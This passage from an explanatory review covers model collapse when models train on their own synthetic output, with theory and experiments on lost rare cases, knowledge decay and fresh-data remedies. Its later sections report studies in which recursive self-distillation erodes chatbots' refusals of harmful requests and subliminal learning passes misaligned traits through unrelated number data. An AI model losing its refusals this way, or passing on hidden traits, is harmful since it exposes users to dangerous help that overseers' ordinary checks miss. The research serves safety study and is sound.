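The decline happened even though most of the data in every round was fresh and real. But the pools were extremely small. A set of 128 pictures with the original proportions contains about 26 bags, 13 of them typical, so chance alone can change the mix a lot from one round to the next. Results also varied between runs, with typical bags ending below half their original share in 35% of the runs with noise and 9% of those without. Zhang and colleagues added the noise artificially and tested it on only one pair of categories,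 at one noise level. It is unclear how closely ordinary paraphrasing or editing of synthetic data resembles this noise.

### Fluent answers with the facts missing

Text can also keep its form while its content becomes wrong. In *Knowledge Collapse in LLMs*, Keisha, Wu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, on mixtures of Wikipedia text and the model's own continuations. Synthetic text made up 25%, 50% or 100% of the mixture. After each round, they asked the model 500 questions from five subjects in MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test of academic knowledge.

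The paper describes three stages. At first the model keeps its knowledge and follows instructions. Then its answers remain well formed and confident, but more of them are wrong. Finally the text becomes incoherent and accuracy approaches the 25% expected from guessing. With 100% synthetic data, the model reached the second stage within a few rounds and then went on to the third. With 50% synthetic data it reached the second stage about halfway through the experiment, and with 25% synthetic data only towards the end.

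One question, based on a passage about Hernando Cortés, was why the Spanish came to the Americas. The original model correctly answered that they wanted to expand Spanish territory, with a probability of 0.999. After six rounds of training with 25% synthetic data, the model answered that they were escaping oppression at home, with a probability of 0.936, and added that the text "explicitly states" this. Results on individual questions can be misleading, though. On a question about ancient India, the original model was wrong, while the model trained with 25% synthetic data was right for several rounds before returning to the original wrong answer.

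In Keisha and colleagues' experiments, the prompt format also affected when performance broke down. With 50% synthetic data, performance on US history failed by generation 6 when prompts included worked examples, but held up until about generation 8 when prompts asked for a short answer. A model can therefore seem to work or fail in the same generation depending on the test. Keisha and colleagues studied only one small model, and with 500 questions a difference of two or three percentage points could easily be due to chance.

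Medical text provides a more direct example of rare content disappearing. He, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*, trained GPT-2 on radiology reports and then ran four more rounds of training on synthetic reports alone. By the last round, masses, nodules and fractures had disappeared from the sample they analysed, while common diagnoses such as pneumonia remained. The vocabulary fell from 12,078 words to about 200. Drift alone can't explain a loss this large, because with datasets of constant size, even a word that appeared only once would have a 31% chance of surviving four rounds. The sampling settings or the training itself must have added a strong bias.

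He et al. also trained a model that writes reports from chest X-rays. Every round used the same authentic X-rays, but the model learned from the previous model's reports. The share of reports that gave false reassurance, stating no acute findings when there was serious disease, rose from 13% to 40% over four rounds. As in the loops where earlier models supplied the labels, authentic inputs did not prevent the decline.

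### Does the damage come from the data or the weights?

A model can inherit its predecessor's errors through the data or through its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. He and colleagues reset the weights to the original pretrained model before each round, so errors could pass only through the data. In *SIGMA*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2026) compared resetting the weights each generation with carrying them forward. They ran OPT-125M for 50 generations on synthetic continuations of 1,000 passages of technical documentation.

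To measure variety, they turned each model's responses to a fixed set of prompts into points in a 384-dimensional space, where texts with similar meanings lie close together. They then calculated the logarithm of a determinant, which falls as the points fill less of the space. After 50 generations it had fallen by 151 in the loop that reset the weights and by 1,537 in the loop that carried them forward. If each fall is divided evenly over the 384 directions, the squared spread in each direction shrank by about a third in the first loop and by 98% in the second.

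The tenfold difference depends on when the two loops are compared. They were almost identical for the first five generations, by the end of which the measure had fallen by 139 with resetting and 127 without. The loop with resetting then levelled off, fluctuating between about 108 and 181 below its starting point. The loop without resetting fell much further but varied widely. It was 305 below its starting point at generation 35, only about twice the drop with resetting, and 2,192 below at generation 42.

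Carrying weights forward also means much more training. By generation 50, the model that inherited its weights had made 250 passes over synthetic text, while each model in the resetting loop had made five. Gu and colleagues therefore can't separate the effect of inheriting errors from the effect of training for so long on such a small dataset. The plateau does suggest that, in this setup, restarting from a model pretrained on authentic text limited the damage, even though the fine-tuning data was entirely synthetic. But resetting didn't prevent a loss of variety. The share of two-word sequences that were unique fell from 73% to 33% with resetting, not much better than the fall from 72% to 25% without it.

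### Why average scores miss rare losses

In several of these experiments, at least one standard score stayed steady or improved while the model was losing content. This can easily happen with perplexity, where lower is better. Suppose text about the bereavement scam makes up 0.05% of the tokens in a test set, and the model's probability for each of those tokens falls a thousandfold. The logarithm of 1,000 is 6.9, so the average logarithm changes by 0.0005 × 6.9, or about 0.0035. A perplexity of 30.0 would rise to 30.1. If the model also assigned every other token a 1% higher probability, perplexity would instead fall to 29.8.

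This matters even more if rare cases disappear completely while common ones barely change. *SynthSentry* (2026), summarizing earlier theory, describes the tail of the distribution as cut off rather than evenly thinned, and concludes that detecting synthetic contamination requires measures sensitive to the tail.

Measures of variety, such as a count of unique words, can also mislead. When He and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B, a larger model, through the loop on notes about glaucoma patients, the number of different words more than tripled, from 11,195 to 37,456. But most of the new vocabulary was irrelevant, and the terms doctors use to distinguish types of glaucoma fell by 79%.

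The choice of test data can also hide the problem. Keisha and colleagues found that between generations 5 and 10, the fully synthetic model's perplexity on authentic Wikipedia text rose sharply, while its perplexity on its own writing stayed stable because it was adapting to its own errors. One of their automatic scores for agreement with the correct answers even rose late in the loop, because long stretches of gibberish happened to share words with those answers.

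A large rise in average perplexity is good evidence that something is wrong. Perplexity on authentic text rose substantially in the OPT-125M experiment and eventually in Zhang's, and it rose from 17 to 787 in another of He and colleagues' experiments, on clinical notes. But if the average stays stable, that is only weak evidence that nothing is wrong, particularly with rare content, which needs its own test cases.

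### How closely do these loops resemble commercial training?

The most obvious difference is scale. Keisha and colleagues used about half a million tokens per round and Gu and colleagues used 64,000, compared with more than 8 trillion tokens of synthetic data for the Trinity models. With trillions of tokens, drift is very slow, and the biases from sampling and filtering matter more.

The data also differs. In most of the language experiments, models continued a passage and had to supply the content themselves. When a model rephrases web text, as it did for most of the Trinity data, the source documents supply the facts. Commercial developers can also filter their data, and they do not need to replace all of it in each round. Full replacement with synthetic data is close to a worst case. In *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?* (2026), a language model's diversity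 fell almost to zero when it trained only on its own output, but its test perplexity kept improving when 10% of the data was authentic.

At two new models a year, ten generations would take five years, giving developers many chances to notice a problem and change the data. Experiments like these show that a mechanism is real and what symptoms it produces, but their timings, such as failure at generation 6, shouldn't be applied to commercial models.

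Harm detectors are trained on datasets closer in size to those in the experiments. The cybersecurity and chemical pipeline described earlier ended with 46,623 dialogues, not trillions of tokens. But detector developers often get their synthetic examples from a general-purpose model that another company trains, and the detector's mistakes don't feed back into that model. Developers would create a training loop if they repeatedly fine-tuned their own generator on its output, or used each detector to label the next detector's training data.

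Zhang tested the labelling version on 5,000 photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard image dataset. From the second generation on, each classifier learned entirely from its predecessor's labels. Accuracy peaked early and then declined over 25 generations, and entropy fell before the decline became visible. Zhang sharpened the labels to make the classifiers overconfident, so a detector trained on less extreme labels would probably decline more slowly.

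## When does authentic data stop the decline?

Researchers disagree about whether model collapse threatens the models that companies train. *Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) reports that a training set that is only 1% synthetic can be enough to cause it. *Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) argues that the threat has become overstated, largely because the most alarming studies delete all earlier data after every round, which developers don't do. The two positions are mathematically compatible, since their proofs assume different training loops and the two sides often mean different things by "collapse".

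### Replacement against accumulation

Linear regression is the simplest place to see how much the loop matters. The model predicts a number from d inputs by giving each input a weight. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, start with T authentic examples whose labels contain random noise of variance σ². The first model estimates the weights, then writes new labels for the same inputs, with fresh noise of the same size. The next model learns from those labels, and so on. The first model's expected squared error is:

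one-round error = σ²d / (T − d − 1)

With 10 inputs, 111 examples and a noise variance of 1, that comes to 10/100, or 0.1.

Under replacement, every round adds an independent error of this size to the weights it inherits, so the expected squared error after n rounds is n times the one-round error. Under accumulation, the nth batch makes up only 1/n of the data. Its labels agree with the previous model apart from the new noise, so the noise shifts the weights by 1/n of what it would have done alone. Squaring that gives 1/n², and the total is:

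error after n rounds = one-round error × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

The sum stays below π²/6, or about 1.645, no matter how many terms it has. After ten rounds, the error is 10 times the one-round error under replacement (1.0 in the example) and about 1.55 times under accumulation (0.155).

Accumulation outperforms replacement partly because it gives later models more data. Gerstgrasser and colleagues therefore also analyse a loop that discards old data but generates ever larger batches, so its nth model trains on as many examples as it would under accumulation. The error in this loop grows much more slowly than under ordinary replacement, but still without limit. The table gives errors as multiples of the error after one round, and includes a loop that uses only authentic data for comparison.

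| What the nth model trains on | 2 rounds | 10 rounds | 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| One new synthetic batch (replacement) | 2 | 10 | 100 |
| n new synthetic batches, no old data | 1.5 | 2.93 | 5.19 |
| The authentic batch and all synthetic batches (accumulation) | 1.25 | 1.55 | 1.63 |
| n authentic batches | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.01 |

Accumulation keeps the error from growing much but doesn't reduce it. Training on ten authentic batches would cut the error to a tenth of the first model's, whereas training on one authentic batch and nine synthetic ones leaves it 55% higher. In this setting, the developer would have done better to stop after the first round.

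The proof assumes that the true relationship is linear, that the inputs are uncorrelated and equally variable, and that every model generates labels without bias, so finite sampling is the only source of error. The same arithmetic works for the bereavement scam from earlier, with its five cases in 10,000 records. Under accumulation, the five original cases never leave the dataset, so the scam can't vanish from it. If models fit their data perfectly, the scam's share settles near 5 in 10,000, typically between about 3.2 and 6.8. Under replacement, the scam has a 42% chance of disappearing within ten rounds.

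A systematic bias still makes the scam rarer. If every model applies a temperature of 0.9 to the choice between the scam and everything else, the scam's share of the accumulated data falls from 5 in 10,000 to about 1.4 in 10,000 by the tenth batch. That batch contains an average of 0.6 examples of the scam.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues also tested accumulation on language models with 9 million to 125 million parameters, which they trained from scratch on TinyStories. Replacement raised the test loss in every configuration, while accumulation kept it level or lowered it, even at a temperature of 0.3. However, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote TinyStories, so the "real" data in this experiment were synthetic too. When the researchers trained an image model on photographs of celebrities, the test error rose slowly even under accumulation. The generated faces still varied in major ways, such as gender,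 but the model no longer seemed to produce glasses and accessories.

Training on all the accumulated data also takes more compute each round. *Collapse or Thrive* (Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) compared replacement and full accumulation with a fixed-budget version, in which the data accumulate but each model trains on a sample of constant size. It tested all three on bell curves, kernel density estimates (a kind of smoothed histogram) and fine-tuned language models. Replacement led to collapse in every setting, while full accumulation kept the test loss from diverging. With a fixed budget, performance declined gradually.

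The fixed budget matters a lot for rare cases. Once there are ten batches of 10,000 records, a sample of 10,000 has a 59% chance of containing none of the five original scam messages. A model trained on such a sample can learn about the scam only from earlier models' imitations. But the originals stay in the pool, so a later sample can still include them, which is impossible when each new batch replaces the last.

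### Eight meanings of "collapse"

Schaeffer and colleagues read 28 papers on model collapse and found eight definitions of it. Under some, collapse means that average error on authentic data rises at all, rises catastrophically, or grows without limit. Under others, it means that variety shrinks to nothing, that rare cases disappear, that distinct categories vanish or blur together, or that models produce things with no counterpart in the original data. The last concerns scaling laws, which describe how much a model improves as its training data grow.

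Researchers define collapse differently, so they can disagree about the same graph. Alemohammad and colleagues trained an image generator on a growing mixture of real and synthetic faces. Its error score doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. They counted this as collapse because the score had got worse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues cited the same curve as evidence that accumulating data avoids collapse, because the score had levelled off. The doubling matters for deciding whether to use the fifth model, while the plateau matters more to someone worried about the next fifty.

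Schaeffer and colleagues' forecast depends on how collapse is defined. They don't expect average error to rise catastrophically or grow without limit in the largest models, because developers keep old data, add new data and filter better over time. But they do expect models to lose some real tail data and some whole categories, though they don't know how much or how fast. Schaeffer co-wrote all three papers that make the reassuring case, so the papers aren't independent of each other.

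They also estimate how many rounds of simple resampling it would take before only one kind of record remains. The expected number grows with the dataset's size multiplied by its entropy. For a dataset as large as all public text, developers could train trillions of models before noticing the onset of collapse. Total collapse from drift is therefore not a practical worry, but the loss of rare cases may still be.

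### Why 1% can matter, and when it does

*Strong Model Collapse* uses the scaling-law definition. Dohmatob and colleagues study a single round of regression on a mixture of authentic and synthetic examples, where the synthetic labels follow a slightly wrong rule. The constant c² measures how wrong that rule is. When there are many more examples (n) than inputs (d), the test error is approximately:

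error = σ²d/n + p²c²

Here p is the synthetic share. More data shrinks the first term but not the second, so the error stops falling once the second term dominates. The only way to remove that floor is to reduce p towards zero.

An example with 100 inputs, a noise variance of 1 and c² = 1 (which Dohmatob and colleagues treat as very poor synthetic data) shows when this would matter. If 10% of the examples are synthetic, the floor is 0.01, and the first term falls to that level at 10,000 examples. If 1% are synthetic, the floor is 0.0001, and the first term takes a million examples to reach it. So a 1% share of bad data caps performance only after the error has become very small, and it wouldn't cause the kind of breakdown that earlier experiments found under full replacement.

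The outcome depends mainly on whether the generator's errors shrink as the developer collects more authentic data. They do in Gerstgrasser and colleagues' loop, because the first model's errors come only from having a finite sample. Dohmatob and colleagues instead assume a mismatch between synthetic and authentic data that stays fixed however much data there is. Real generators have both kinds of error. A generator that refuses to write certain threats will still refuse after the developer doubles the dataset, so the fixed mismatch is at least partly the right model for harm detectors.

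Giving the synthetic examples less weight doesn't solve the problem either, because in the same theory the best weight for them tends to zero as authentic data become plentiful. There is less evidence from language models. When Dohmatob and colleagues trained GPT-2 models on simple stories, moderate amounts of synthetic text slowed the gains from extra data. They expected a plateau to follow but didn't observe one. Their theory also predicts that poor synthetic data often harms larger models more, although this can reverse once the model is large relative to the dataset.

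### How much fresh authentic data is enough?

Old authentic data can limit the damage, but in these theories only fresh authentic data can reduce the error to zero. Several results from 2025 and 2026 address how much of it a loop needs.

The smallest figure comes from a King's College London press release, *Scientists come up with way to overcome AI 'Data Cannibalism'* (2026), which says that one outside data point prevents collapse "in all cases". The preprint behind it, *Lost in Retraining* (Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi, 2025), claims only that one point in every round of retraining may be enough, depending on the model and on where the point comes from.

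The proof covers exponential families, a class of standard distributions that includes the bell curve and the Poisson distribution. Each model picks the parameters that make its data most probable (maximum likelihood) and generates most of the next round's data. If it generates all of the data, variety always collapses. The preprint's Poisson example, in which the model learns how often something happens on average, can be solved exactly. Without outside data, the learned rate eventually falls to zero. Adding a prior belief about the rate doesn't prevent this, even though the press release presents prior beliefs as an alternative remedy.

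With m authentic messages per round, the model's rate never gets stuck at zero, but this is a weak guarantee for anything rare. In the long run, the rate follows a gamma distribution with shape 2mr, where r is the true rate. If a slur appears 0.05 times per message on average, and each round includes one authentic message among a huge number of synthetic ones, the shape is 0.1 and the model's rate is less than a hundredth of the true rate slightly more than half of the time. With 100 authentic messages per round, the shape is 10 and the typical error is about 32%. A slur that appears once in 2,000 messages would need 10,000 authentic messages per round for the same accuracy. The number of authentic messages needed depends on how rare the slur is and hardly at all on the amount of synthetic data.

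Accumulation gives stronger results when fresh authentic data keeps arriving. Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, assume that authentic and synthetic records arrive mixed together and can't be told apart. For each round, they multiply the authentic share of the new batch by that batch's share of the whole pool. The fitted distribution converges to the true one exactly when the sum of these products over all rounds is infinite. With equal batches, the nth batch is roughly 1/n of the pool, and 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without bound, so any constant authentic share above zero is enough. Even a share that shrinks like 1/ln(n) is enough, but one that shrinks like 1/√n is not.

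No developer will run infinitely many rounds, so how fast the error falls matters more than where it ends up. If under half of each batch is synthetic, halving the squared error takes about twice as much data, the same as with authentic data alone. At 90% synthetic it takes 32 times as much, and at 99% about 10^15 times. In one of Turgeman and Tirer's calculations, a pool of a million records, around 100,000 of them authentic, gave an estimate of the average only about as accurate as 100 authentic records would have given. Being able to pick out the authentic records would therefore have increased the effective sample size about a thousandfold.

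These theorems hold for a bell curve that never changes and for models that sample from it faithfully. Turgeman and Tirer also trained an image generator repeatedly on CIFAR-10 photographs. Its pictures became better than the first model's at every proportion of fresh data they tried. But when most of each batch was synthetic, the improvement eventually stopped, which the theory doesn't predict.

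*Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?* extends the guarantee to a much wider range of models. After t rounds, the distance from the true distribution shrinks at least as fast as t raised to the power −min(p, a), where a is the share of fresh data and p reflects how fast the model learns from authentic data alone. With 10% fresh data, halving the distance could take 1,024 times as many rounds. This agrees with Turgeman and Tirer's factor of 32, which is for halving the squared error, a smaller improvement than halving the distance.

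The guarantee requires a convex measure of distance and a learner that converges at a known rate for every distribution in a broad class. Cross-entropy, the usual training objective for language models, doesn't directly meet these conditions. The GPT-2-sized model that kept improving with 10% authentic data is encouraging, but it doesn't test the theorem.

Adding fresh data in each training round can limit the decline even without accumulating all the earlier data. *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan, 2026) studies diffusion models, which are often used to generate images. Each round trains on a mixture of fresh data and the latest model's output. If the fresh share is a, an error's contribution is multiplied by (1 − a)^(2m) after m rounds. After five rounds, about 35% of the contribution remains with 10% fresh data, and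 only 0.1% remains with 50%.

Authentic data can stop the decline when each round's training error is small and the errors from all rounds add up to a finite total, so training must keep getting more accurate. If every round adds at least a fixed amount of error, a gap from the true distribution persists. The second case seems closer to practice, since a new model usually makes some new mistakes. Khelifa and colleagues also note that the number of samples needed to keep errors small may grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, though more slowly if the data have a simpler underlying structure.

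Developers also train on the output of other companies' models, which makes the loop harder to see. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (Wu, Zhou and Su, 2026) represents each model or data source as a node, with an arrow to every model that learns from it. A source that never updates counts as stable, whether it is authentic data or a frozen model that once learned from authentic data. The paper says a model has collapsed when its error is much larger than it would be if the model had trained on the same amount of authentic data.

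In one example, a model learns from two sources, one stable and one that trains only on its own output. The model still collapses, because the second source keeps getting worse and keeps supplying data. A detector developer who buys examples from several vendors could be in this position if one vendor repeatedly fine-tunes its generator on the generator's own writing. A frozen generator would not cause this particular problem. The proofs cover linear regression and a broader family of statistical estimators, and they require every model to be estimating the same fixed distribution.

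Most of these guarantees also assume that generators sample from the distribution they learned. *Heat Death of Generative Models in Closed-Loop Learning* (2024) analyses generators that favour likely outputs instead, as language models do at low temperatures. Under its assumptions, one output ends up dominating the dataset, and the paper extends its results to loops that receive a limited amount of outside data each round. A developer who relies on a small share of fresh data should therefore check the sampling settings too.

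### Synthetic data in large-scale training

The best large-scale evidence covers only one round of training on synthetic data. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, a study led by researchers at Meta, trained models with up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. At the larger data budgets, models trained on one-third rephrased web text and two-thirds ordinary web text reached a given test loss 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on ordinary web text alone. The best share of rephrased text was usually around 30%.

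Training on generated textbooks alone gave clearly worse results than training on web text, and for smaller models and budgets the best share of textbooks in the training data was often below 5%. A more capable generator didn't necessarily help. Rephrased text from a model with 70 billion parameters was no better for training than text from one with 8 billion, and in one style it was worse.

These findings seem to conflict with *Strong Model Collapse*. The Meta study projects that almost every mixture with synthetic text would reach a lower minimum loss than web text alone. But *Strong Model Collapse* assumes that the authentic data come from exactly the distribution used for testing. The Meta study trained on unfiltered web pages and tested on Wikipedia and 14 other collections of English text, so its authentic data didn't match the test distribution any more than its synthetic data did.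 Rephrasing messy pages in the style of an encyclopedia could plausibly lower the loss by bringing them closer to the test material. The floor in the *Strong Model Collapse* formula could still exist for textbook-style data, which fits the weaker results there.

The projections extend well beyond the largest models the study trained. The tests measured average loss on text, but didn't cover repeated rounds of training on synthetic data or check particular rare categories. The rephrased data had a slightly narrower vocabulary than the web text, which evidently didn't hurt average loss.

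Developers' accounts also suggest that the kind of synthetic data matters. Arcee relied mostly on rephrased web text for its Trinity models. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* describes two earlier cases. Meta gave Llama 4 synthetic reasoning data in a separate stage after the initial training. Microsoft credited textbook-style data with improving Phi-4's reasoning, but acknowledged that it risked weaker factual grounding and more hallucination.

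### What verification can add

Developers can also check synthetic examples before training on them. *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?* cites a 2025 result by Feng and colleagues that verification can mitigate collapse if it is effective enough. This makes sense if the check adds information the generator lacked. For example, running tests can reveal errors even in a program that a model generated with high confidence.

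Harmful content has no equivalent of a test suite, so the verifier is usually a person or another model. It can still remove many mistakes. Suppose a developer asks for abusive messages and 80% of the results are abusive. A judge about as accurate as the one in the Roblox project would accept 90% of the abusive messages and 9% of the others, which would reduce the share of non-abusive messages from 20% to 2.4%.

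But if the judge recognised only 20% of the messages containing a new kind of abuse, their share of the abusive examples would fall by more than three-quarters in one round. The dataset would look cleaner by every overall measure while its coverage got worse. Verification therefore protects the accuracy of the examples much better than their range, unless the verifier has information about harms that was not available to the generator.

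### Bounded errors, rare cases and later events

In their 2025 review of the field, Schaeffer and colleagues knew of no work connecting accumulation to any definition of collapse other than average error. The later convergence results help, but a rare category can still be missing for a long time. Khelifa and colleagues measure distance by the squared relative error in each record's probability, averaged over authentic records. If a model loses the bereavement scam completely, the relative error is 100% for 0.05% of records, which adds 0.0005 to the distance. An error of 10% in either direction on every other record would add about 0.01, twenty times as much.

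A loop that converges to the true distribution must eventually recover the scam, because a model without it can't get closer than 0.0005 to that distribution, but a loop may never recover it if its error only stays bounded. The loop that produced celebrity pictures without glasses had kept all its authentic photographs, and in the clothing experiment typical bags became rarer even though more than half of each training pool was fresh, authentic data.

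None of these theorems covers a world that keeps changing in new ways. *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?* proves that if the authentic data always come from the same biased source, the models converge to the biased distribution. An archive that ends in 2021 is a biased source for the messages people send in 2026, so even models that matched it exactly would miss a slur coined in 2023.

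Fresh data can contain the new slur, but adding it to a growing pool dilutes it. Suppose the pool already holds ten batches of 10,000 records when a new harm appears in 0.05% of current messages. If the next batch is 10% authentic, it includes 1,000 current messages, which contain an average of 0.5 cases of the new harm. There is about a 61% chance that none of the 110,000 records now in the pool shows it.

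## Can safe behaviour drift across model generations too?

In the loops described in earlier sections, models lost variety, knowledge or rare cases. Refusing dangerous requests is also learned behaviour, and a model can lose it by training on its own output, even if that output starts out entirely safe. *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang, 2026) showed this in two open-weight chatbots.

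### How self-distillation works

Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. In self-distillation, the same model serves as both. The teacher's prompt includes extra text, such as an instruction or a comment on an answer, and the student learns to imitate the teacher's output without that text. Developers can use this to build the effect of a helpful prompt into a model's weights. Meta used a version of this method in safety training for Llama 2.

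When the teacher writes the answers, the training loss adds up a gap for every word:

loss = Σ KL(teacher's prediction, with the cue ‖ student's prediction, without it)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two predictions match and grows as they move further apart. In another version, the student writes the answers and training moves each of its predictions towards the teacher's.

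The process is recursive when the updated student becomes the next teacher. Abdel Sadek and colleagues updated the model after every answer, so each update was a very small model generation.

### From refusing to complying

The training set consisted of 20 harmful requests. Before training, the 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3 and Phi-4 either refused or safely answered all of them. The cue was a short phrase unrelated to safety, either "Excellent" or "I like Owls".

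The researchers tested the trained models on SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 other unsafe requests, and used a judge model to mark each response as a refusal or as compliance. With "Excellent" as the cue and the teacher writing the answers, compliance rose from 31% to 97% for Qwen3 and from 26% to 94% for Phi-4. This took six passes through the 20 requests (120 updates) for Qwen3 and four passes (80 updates) for Phi-4. When the student wrote the answers, compliance reached about 50%. With the owl cue, Phi-4's compliance rose as high as 89%.

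Scores on school mathematics and on following explicit instructions did not fall. A developer who checked only those abilities would have seen nothing wrong.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also replaced the fixed cue with a simulated user, a smaller Qwen3 model told to be friendly and accept refusals. Qwen3's compliance rose from 31% to as much as 55% when the user commented on the student's answers. The user had to praise every answer it saw, including any unsafe ones. That praise can't fully explain the rise, because compliance reached 64% in another version where the user only stated a style preference before the teacher answered.

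Larger Qwen3 models generally changed more. The smallest, with 0.6 billion parameters, became slightly less compliant, while compliance rose by 66 percentage points in the 14-billion-parameter model and 64 points in the 32-billion-parameter model. The increase probably levelled off because both models were close to maximum compliance. The researchers suggest that larger models respond more strongly to text in their prompts, so self-distillation changes them more. They tested no models above 32 billion parameters, so the trend may not extend to the largest commercial models.

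### How much the result supports

The headline figures come from checkpoints (saved versions of the model) that the researchers chose for high misalignment. They discarded any checkpoint that produced broken text more than 5% of the time, then kept the one with the highest combined score on a separate set of questions from two safety benchmarks. The figures show how unsafe the model can become before its text breaks down, and a developer who stopped at an arbitrary point might see much less misalignment. But selection alone can't explain a rise of 66 points. Repeated tests of the same model typically differed by only one or two points, so picking the highest of many noisy scores would add a few points at most.

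With the control cue, "Do not help with my request", compliance stayed about the same or fell. So whether recursion erodes refusals depends on the cue.

The requests matter as well. In preliminary tests, randomly chosen harmless requests did not produce the effect. The researchers did find harmless requests that produced it, but only by searching for them. Mixing random harmless requests with harmful ones gave little protection, as these SORRY-Bench compliance rates show:

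| Harmful requests among the 20 | Qwen3, teacher writes | Qwen3, student writes | Phi-4, teacher writes | Phi-4, student writes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31% | 31% | 26% | 26% |
| 15 | 88% | 49% | 99% | 79% |
| 10 | 84% | 48% | 94% | 98% |
| 5 | 72% | 14% | 90% | 75% |

Each figure comes from a single trained model, so small differences between rows mean little. But compliance rose in 11 of the 12 combinations.

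In the two most informative tests, the researchers removed the recursion. In one, they fine-tuned the original models on their own first answers to the 20 requests. In the other, they kept the original model as the teacher throughout. Compliance did not rise in either test, so the effect depends on updating the teacher.

Even a small effect could add up if each student becomes the next teacher. Suppose a model starts 99% of its answers to harmful requests with the usual words of a refusal, or odds of 99 to 1, and the cue lowers those odds by a tenth. A student that copies a fixed teacher ends up at 89 to 1, or 98.9%, and stays there. If each student becomes the next teacher and the cue lowers the odds by another tenth each round, the usual refusal opens fewer than half of the answers after 44 rounds.

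This resembles the explanation that Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose. They found that the trained model's predictions differed from the original's mostly in the first few words of an answer, where earlier research also found much of the effect of safety training. The explanation is incomplete, because adding either cue to the original models' prompts did not make them more compliant. The first small shift must have been away from the usual wording of a refusal but not yet towards compliance, and the researchers don't know which properties of a cue cause it.

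This process differs from the random loss of rare categories, which has no preferred direction and slows down with more data. Here the cue pushed the models in a consistent direction, and behaviour that the original models did not show on the training requests became common. If the loop ran long enough, the text broke down, for example into repetitions of the cue, but the refusals disappeared well before that.

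Few developers would repeatedly train a chatbot on 20 harmful requests with the word "Excellent" attached. They are more likely to train it on conversations with satisfied users, and in that case the effect was smaller but still large. The experiment is good evidence that a model can lose its refusals this way, but only weak evidence about how often this happens in commercial training.

### Biases that grow while other scores hold up

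Social bias can also increase across model generations while standard scores look fine. In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) trained a small Qwen model on 27,752 professional biographies, then repeatedly on its own versions of them. Each synthetic biography kept the first 30 tokens of a human-written one.

They measured bias by asking the model to choose between two professions for each person, then comparing its accuracy for men and women. Over five rounds, the typical gap within a profession rose from 13.2 to 19.4 percentage points. Among nurses, the model was 9 points less accurate for men than for women at the start and 43 points less accurate by the end. When they trained repeatedly on the human-written biographies instead, the overall gap stayed between 11 and 13 points.

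Proskurina and colleagues conclude that bias grows before general performance suffers. Their perplexity scores are poor evidence for this, because they measured perplexity on each round's own training text, which was becoming more predictable. The MMLU scores are more useful. After one round, the gap had already reached 15.8, while MMLU accuracy had barely moved from 42%. By the fifth round, accuracy had fallen to 32%, but it also fell to 35% with human-written text, so repeated training on a small dataset caused much of the loss.

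A falling bias score isn't always an improvement either. When the model wrote whole biographies from a few examples, the gap peaked at 18.8 in the second round and had fallen back to 13.5 by the fifth. By then its MMLU accuracy was 25%, no better than guessing.

Earlier work found similar patterns in classifiers. In Taori and Hashimoto's experiments, described earlier, having people supply half of the new labels instead of a fifth lowered the image labeller's final share of "female" labels by only 2 percentage points. In their dog experiment, overall accuracy improved as the bias grew, because the dataset was also getting larger.

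Taori and Hashimoto also tested toxic language, which bears more directly on harm detectors. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on sentences of which 23% were toxic, then ran 13 rounds in which the model wrote 80% of the new text. With top-p sampling, 14.5% of its output was toxic at the start and at the end. With beam search, the figure fell about 3 points, to 11.5%. That drop might be welcome in a chatbot, but a developer training a detector on the text would have fewer toxic examples in each round.

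Losses in accuracy and fairness can go unnoticed when each classifier is tested against the previous one's labels. Wyllie and colleagues found that accuracy on coloured digits fell by 10 to 15% over 40 generations when measured on authentic test data, but when they used the previous classifier's labels, accuracy was nearly 100% and the groups appeared to fare almost equally well. A company that checks each new detector against the old detector's decisions would be relying on the same misleading test.

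Wyllie and colleagues reduced unfairness in several datasets by balancing the groups in each training batch. This didn't work for one dataset of faces, because the original generator rarely produced convincing examples of most of the racial groups.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A model can also pass on a trait through text unrelated to that trait. Cloud and colleagues first reported this effect in *Subliminal Learning* (2025), and *Nature* published a later version of the paper in 2026. In the standard experiment, researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats and have it continue sequences of random numbers. They remove anything that isn't a correctly formatted number and fine-tune a student model on the rest. The student becomes more likely to name the cat as its favourite animal. Cloud and colleagues also transmitted misaligned behaviour this way.

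The effect appears most reliably when teacher and student come from the same base model. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) point out in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* that the standard experiment is a form of distillation from a teacher given extra text, as in *Progressive Misalignment*. They prove that, under mild conditions, the prompt that produced the teacher's numbers makes them more probable on average than any other prompt does. The numbers therefore contain enough information to identify the instruction to love cats, although a person reading them would see only digits.

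*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) summarises research that traced the transfer to a few positions in the text, where teachers with different traits would have chosen different tokens. Hiding those positions during training removes most of the effect.

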